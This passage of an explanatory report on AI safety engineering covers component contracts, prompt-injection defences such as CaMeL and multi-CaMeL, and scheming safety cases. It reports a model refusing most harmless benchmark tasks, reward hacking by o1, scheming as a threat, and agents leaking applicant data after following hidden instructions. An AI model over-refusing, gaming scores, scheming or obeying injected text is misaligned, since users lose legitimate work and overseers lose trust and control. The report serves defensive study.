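3. They ask whether the car needs the guarantee. It does, because the camera is the only sensor that detects pedestrians.
4. They change the car, limit its use or ask for more evidence.

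On lit roads, the car needs 7.5 + 18.75 + 2 = 28.25 m, well within the guaranteed 45 m. In the dark, there is no guaranteed detection distance, so the engineers can't calculate how slowly the car would have to drive.

The supplier could provide that distance. Suppose it runs another 3,000 approaches on unlit roads with headlights and can guarantee detection by 20 m. The speed v then has to satisfy

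0.5·v + v²/12 + 2 ≤ 20,

which gives v ≤ 12 m/s, or about 43 km/h. The car also needs a reliable way to tell that a road is unlit, so the engineers have to add a light sensor to their analysis.

If the carmaker ignores the mismatch, it can still calculate an upper bound. As long as the rest of the car works whenever the guarantee holds,

P(failure) ≤ P(A is false) + P(G fails while A is true).

If 2% of approaches happen on unlit roads, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. The true rate could be far lower, but the contract provides no way to find out. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* raises the same problem, that contracts can't quantify safety when a component doesn't meet them. In the study, TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

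### Separate guarantees for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, replace the single guarantee with one for each situation, such as rain at night, and attach an uncertainty to each. If the component succeeds r times and fails s times in a situation, then

belief = r / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)
expected success rate = belief + uncertainty / 2.

The last formula assumes that success and failure are equally likely before there is any evidence. When the situation is uncertain, the system divides each result among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% probability that it was raining when a failure happened, that failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.

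In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 steps. Herd and colleagues then tested YOLOv12, an object detector, on 10,000 images from a driving dataset. For people, the results included:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
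| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 0.653 does not show the poor result in fog. Weighting each situation by how often it occurred gave the same 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because this calculation accounts for how little data some situations have. A customer with a different operational profile can apply its own weights to the separate guarantees. If half of its pedestrians appeared in clear daylight and half in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected rate would be 0.45.

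An uncertainty value of 0.083 doesn't mean that the true rate is within 8 points of the estimate. If the 22 observations in fog were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. That whole range is well below the 65% for clear days, yet Herd and colleagues group this situation with those where the detector seems adequate and only needs more testing. Several of the 22 people may have been in the same picture, though, which would widen the range.

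The success rates also don't translate directly into the guarantee the carmaker needs. A distant, half-hidden person counts as much as someone standing in front of the car. Old observations count as much as new ones, so a long record of good results could hide a recent decline. The number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions produce 1,024 situations, many of which would have hardly any data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say the method doesn't cover attacks or conditions nobody anticipated. So far they have applied it only to single components, and they leave combining the contracts of several components to future work.

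### Assumptions that are hard to state or check

Engineers can state a speed limit exactly, but "at least half visible" is open to interpretation, and nobody can translate it into a condition on pixels. The regions that Păsăreanu and colleagues use are exact, but they don't correspond to anything a carmaker could look for on a road. Šljivo and colleagues accept that contracts will contain informal parts, which people have to review. The sample contract mostly describes the scene rather than the image, so an integrator can at least measure the light or the visibility. But this means the supplier can support the guarantee only with tests.

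Integrators may also fail to check the assumptions. Šljivo and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 requires someone to validate them but gives little guidance on how. *Safety Element out of Context* examined the practice in 2012, when dividing safety work between companies was already a known difficulty. Some suppliers deal with this by talking to customers early. In Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, a manager at the chip maker Renesas describes confirming the assumptions with carmakers and their direct suppliers when development begins.

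A supplier can also build the checks into the component. In the wheel loader, for example, the arm software switches itself off if an input is out of range. The pedestrian detector could be designed to not start if the camera is too slow, and to report when the car is going too fast or the road is too dark.

Such runtime monitors can't check every assumption. To check whether a pedestrian is half visible, the system would first have to detect the pedestrian. Similarly, a monitor could compare TaxiNet's estimates with the aircraft's true position only if it knew that position. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* therefore also computes an assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. This assumption is stricter, so a monitor that checks it can raise an alarm when the aircraft is safe. For some systems, no such assumption exists.

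Frequent false alarms, like those of the failure monitor tested in *TRIM*, can make a monitor useless. The system also needs a safe response to an alarm, and a supplier that doesn't know the system can't choose one. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause an accident.

### Interactions that nobody listed

A contract covers only the interactions that someone thought of. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call a system complex if its parts interact in ways that nobody could predict by studying the parts. They add that automated vehicles interact with human drivers and other manufacturers' vehicles, over which a single manufacturer has little control.

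Suppose the car's nose dips when it brakes, which tilts the camera downwards. The contract specifies the camera's height but not its angle, and the supplier ran all 3,000 approaches at constant speed. The detector might lose the pedestrian just after the brakes engage. The guarantee would then fail even though the car satisfies every listed assumption. The assume-guarantee rule would still be valid, but its first statement would be false for this car.

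A closed-loop test of the complete car would probably reveal this problem, because the camera tilts in every hard stop. Rarer interactions may show up only in data from many cars on the road, after people have already been at risk. The supplier also has to hear about the failure, add the missing assumption to the contract and warn every other customer using the same version.

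## Judging general-purpose models whose uses are not known

The supplier of the pedestrian detector at least knew that its customers wanted to find pedestrians. The developer of a large language model, a network that generates text, knows much less, because customers keep finding new uses for the model after the developer has tested it. Some customers build agents, in which the model uses tools such as a search engine or an email account.

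Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why it is hard to write a safety case, an argument that a system is safe in a stated context, for a general-purpose model. In aviation or nuclear power, such an argument can rely on a clear system boundary, a stable design and known ways of failing. Developers of a language model discover many of its abilities only after training, and its behaviour changes with the prompt, further training and the software around it. The company that runs the model may also update it without telling customers.

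### The dispute over safety as a model property

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model never receives. To rule out phishing, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write any email, including ordinary marketing.

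Disinformation raises the same problem, because someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed where attackers use the model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which also work against emails that people write.

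They make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included intimate images of people who had not consented, then withdrew the example because a model can't tell whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nude images, since this hinders legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they expect the argument to apply less strongly to accidents and to attacks on the model itself.

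In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its context, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they don't consider testing and aligning models useless. But they place defences outside the model unless an exception applies, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

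That decision depends on more than what the model can know. Suppose a developer could make the model refuse an entire class of requests. Let p be the share of those requests that are harmful, H the harm that refusing one of them prevents, and B the benefit lost by refusing a harmless one. Refusal is worthwhile if

p · H > (1 − p) · B.

For sexual images of children, p is 1. For emails, p is small, and H is small too if the attacker could write the email by hand or use another model. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a model adds to what was already possible.

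It is harder to decide whether a model should refuse requests about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the real obstacle, which would make H small. But if a newer model helped with the laboratory work as well, H could be a million times B, and refusal would be worthwhile even if only two requests in a million were harmful. The best policy for biology may therefore differ from the best policy for email, even though the same kind of information about users' purposes is missing in both cases.

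Safeguards in the model therefore suit content that is harmful in every context and abilities that could contribute to a disaster nobody else can prevent. The surrounding system is a better place to defend against harms that depend on who receives the output or what the model is allowed to do.

### Upstream and downstream safety

The dispute partly reflects two professional traditions, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns the general model, for example whether it could evade human control or help someone make a weapon. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which starts with a particular use. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on its force, because frail people may move unpredictably. If the same robot works in a factory, maintenance staff need a reliable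 way to disable it before they start work.

The two traditions also measure different things. A safety engineer may have to show that a system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. In upstream tests, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, can have success rates of tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues note that these rates look alarming, but that the risk they imply depends on the context. Suppose a jailbreak works in 20% of attempts and each success causes one dangerous failure. The system meets the engineer's target if someone tries once in a million hours, but misses it by a factor of 200,000 if someone tries every hour.

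McDermid and colleagues doubt that engineers can analyse a component in advance for all its uses. One of them advised on an electric motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and covering every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case in layers. The developer bases the argument about the general model on tests of its abilities and safeguards. Separate arguments cover the model as adapted for a particular purpose and the complete system, including its backups, monitoring and human oversight. Tests of the general model would identify general ways it fails, and engineers who use the model would trace the effects of each one through their own system. For example, if a model does worse on data unlike its training data, an engineer would ask whether French and German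 road signs differ enough to send a car on an unsafe path. They say that connecting the layers in this way still requires research.

### Hidden instructions in a summariser and an agent

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on language models that makes the role of the surrounding system easy to see. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

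Suppose tests find that a model follows 5% of such instructions. One company uses it to summarise documents, another lets it read a mailbox and send email, and a third lets it write drafts but not send them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical task for the second system, which is to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager.

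| System | What a hidden instruction can achieve | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser without tools | A false or incomplete summary | The reader can check the document |
| Agent that drafts emails | A misleading draft | The user reads the draft before sending it |
| Agent that sends emails | Private information goes to the attacker | Nothing, unless the system restricts sending |

If the model follows 5% of hidden instructions and an attacker sends 50 emails, each an independent attempt, the probability that it follows at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. For the summariser, that means at least one bad summary. For the agent that sends emails, it can mean a leak. If the model followed only 0.5% of hidden instructions, the probability would fall to about 22%, but an attacker could raise it back to about 92% by sending 500 emails.

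A summariser can cause serious harm too. If a recruiter's software rejects applicants based on summaries, someone can miss out on a job because of a false summary that nobody checked. A human check may also protect less than the table suggests. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired users may approve unsafe actions, and that reviewing an email is harder through a voice assistant than on a screen.

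### Designs that tolerate a model's mistakes

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They therefore restrict agents so that untrusted text, once read, can't trigger any harmful action. One partial way to do this is to fix the list of actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to her boss, the agent plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before it opens the calendar. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry can still change what the email says, but it can't add a recipient or a third step.

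Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) develops this idea into a complete system. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a "quarantined" model without tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
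4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

The plan protects the choice and order of actions. Untrusted text can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add an action, even if the quarantined model follows hidden instructions. The policies protect the data inside each action, for example by blocking an email that would send private information to someone who has no right to read it. Writing those policies requires knowledge of the particular system. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

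Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a related system called FIDES, which labels all data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. Once an untrusted email has entered the model's context, the system can block any email to an outside address. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but every design in the comparison was open to attack without them. The extra machinery alone reduced completed tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. When both had to obey the policies, however, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, because it can keep untrusted text out of the context and so avoid some of the blocks.

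CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant step, while CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. Suppose an agent in a security centre may disconnect a computer from the network only after somebody approves. CaMeL would detect a missing approval at the last step, possibly after a long analysis. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a small state model, tests the rule on every path, and returns any failing path to the planner for repair. The state model includes loop behaviour that the real program cannot produce, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

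Planning in advance is harder when an agent needs to look before it acts. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker who changes what the screen shows can still steer the program into the wrong branch. A policy can't check a click the way it can check the recipient of an email, because a click has no fixed meaning.

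Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages and the third coordinated the other two. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the database contained a hidden instruction. The first agent and the coordinator treated the instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent's guarantee assumed that its instructions came from a trusted user, and the coordinator broke that assumption.

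Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They compared attack success rates for five models on 949 combinations of a task and an attack:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
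| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column is a poor guide to the models' robustness. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out many of the attackers' instructions. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor predict errors of this kind when a model has to judge safety without context. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark, but the set of attacks is fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which adapted attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

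The 949 cases also combine only 97 tasks with 35 attacker goals. Zero successful attacks would put the true success rate below about 0.4% if all the cases were independent, but it could be as high as 8% if only the 35 goals count as independent. The stronger reason to trust multi-CaMeL is its design, which keeps untrusted text out of the instructions.

On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. These losses would be large for a summariser without tools, but they may be acceptable for an agent that can transfer money.

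### Training one model against another

A developer's own training process can also exploit a model's weaknesses, as the research organisation FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Developers often train a language model using a second model that scores its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer learns to predict which answers people would prefer, and training adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. If the scorer overrates some kind of bad answer, training tends to produce more answers of that kind, even though nobody intends it.

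Selection for high scores can make rare errors common. Suppose a scorer gives its highest marks to one bad answer in every 1,000 answers. If training generates n independent answers and rewards the best-scoring one, the chance that they include such a bad answer is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Answers generated (n) | Chance of a bad answer with top marks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% |

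A scorer that is right 99.9% of the time on average may still be a poor guide for training, because training will search for the scorer's errors. The developer runs the training and so knows this part of the system context, which makes the scorer's robustness directly relevant to safety.

FAR.AI subjectively rated the risk that a main model exploits its helper. It rated the risk as high for training on learned scores, and low to medium for imitation, where the model copies examples, and for tools that only audit the model. FAR.AI was less worried about weaknesses in the main model itself, as long as the model's aims are sound.

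FAR.AI used the board game Go to show that greater ability doesn't guarantee robustness. Its researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman program, and the opponent beat KataGo in 97% of their games. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society.

The main objection is that people keep giving feedback during training. When bad answers score too highly, people mark them down and the developer updates the scorer. The scorer then only has to be accurate for the answers that the current model produces. Poor robustness therefore means poor sample efficiency, so training needs more human feedback. Developers can also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits its search for high-scoring answers. Those who make this objection expect the problem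 to shrink, because more capable models tend to learn more from each example.

The main question is how much more human feedback the developer would need for training. Suppose a scorer has 10,000 weaknesses. If each human correction fixes 100 related weaknesses, 100 corrections are enough, but if each fixes only one, the developer needs 10,000, and training may exploit new weaknesses faster than people can correct them. A model might also learn from the faulty scores to hide bad behaviour, and later corrections could make it better at hiding.

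Recent evidence gives each side some support. McDermid and colleagues report that OpenAI found new examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, by examining the written reasoning of its o1 model. So training a much more capable model still exploited errors in its scoring, but people noticed. GPT-5.5's resistance to hidden instructions suggests that newer models can be more robust, but resisting a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that it would withstand a long search for weaknesses if it were used as a scorer.

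A developer can also audit the main model with a scorer that played no part in its training. As with networks that vote, this helps less if that scorer and the one used in training learned from the same data. The audit stops being independent if the developer retrains the model until it passes, because the audit then helps select the model.

### Tests that leave out the user or the situation

Most safety tests of language models rate an answer without considering who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the rating changes when the rater knows about the user. Three leading models of 2025 answered common questions about health and money. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile of the user and once with one written by a professional. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, meaning "safe".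 For users with several serious problems, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few such problems, they scored between 5 and 6.

Users might mention some of these facts themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study in which they added up to five facts to each question. They chose either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither set closed the gap. The researchers had not validated the rating model against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

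A profile can only help testers who know which circumstances matter. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses the case in which a model behaves badly only in situations that are rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow, and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of such situations in the tests, δ their share in use, and L the difference in average harm between these situations and all others, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, the expected error of any estimate of the risk can be at least

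(δ · L / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If ε is 1 in 100,000, δ is 10% and L is 1, then 10,000 tests can still leave an expected error of about 2.3 percentage points. That many tests would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including the situation at all, and testers would need about 300,000 to raise that chance to 95%.

The limit is much weaker for testers who choose their inputs deliberately. Srivastava's bound for them is (ε · L / 4) · (1 − m · ε), which is about 0.0002 percentage points in this example. To prove a substantial limit for these testers, Srivastava has to assume that the system in use supplies a cryptographically protected secret signal that they can't guess. Testers who think of snow can test in snow. The harder problem is situations that nobody thinks of, and a language model with unknown uses will face many of them. Srivastava also analyses tests that inspect the model's internals,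 but using them to estimate the risk in use requires inputs from actual use, which a developer doesn't have before deployment.

### What a developer can claim before deployment

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims the developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm this way: matching the most skilled humans at avoiding detection, and understanding its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing the argument and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

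No model of the system was found in the published case, which doesn't specify whether it covers only the network or also its memory, tools and safeguards. The case applies to "internal deployment" but doesn't say which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what supervision. Google has about 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain products such as Android and Chrome, so the possible harm depends heavily on who has access.

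Barrett and colleagues concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks tested. They found only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in deployment, where it might have other tools and more information.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, although nobody was trying to hide anything. Their other main example is weaker. An erroneous software update cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

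Barrett and colleagues had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it purely as research. The company may have an internal description of the system. They praised the company for publishing the argument and regarded the argument's gaps as typical of the field.

A developer that doesn't know its customers' systems can still make useful claims. It can report how the model behaved, along with the version, the tests and how hard the testers tried to make it fail. It can claim that the model lacked a dangerous ability in those tests, if it names the tools, memory and extra training the tests included, because adding more of these later might give the model that ability. It can also guarantee a property of a system it built itself, such as an agent designed so that hidden text can't add steps to its plan.

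The developer of the model that follows 5% of hidden instructions should tell customers to expect some attacks to succeed. An agent that reads untrusted documents should not be able to send private data or money without a check outside the model. The developer should also warn customers before each update, so they can repeat their tests.

Conditions like these protect people only if customers want to follow them. Someone who wants help with a weapon will ignore them, so the developer has to rely on safeguards in the model and on monitoring how people use it. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run a copy that the developer can't monitor or withdraw. The developer therefore needs evidence about whether the model can give such help before releasing it.
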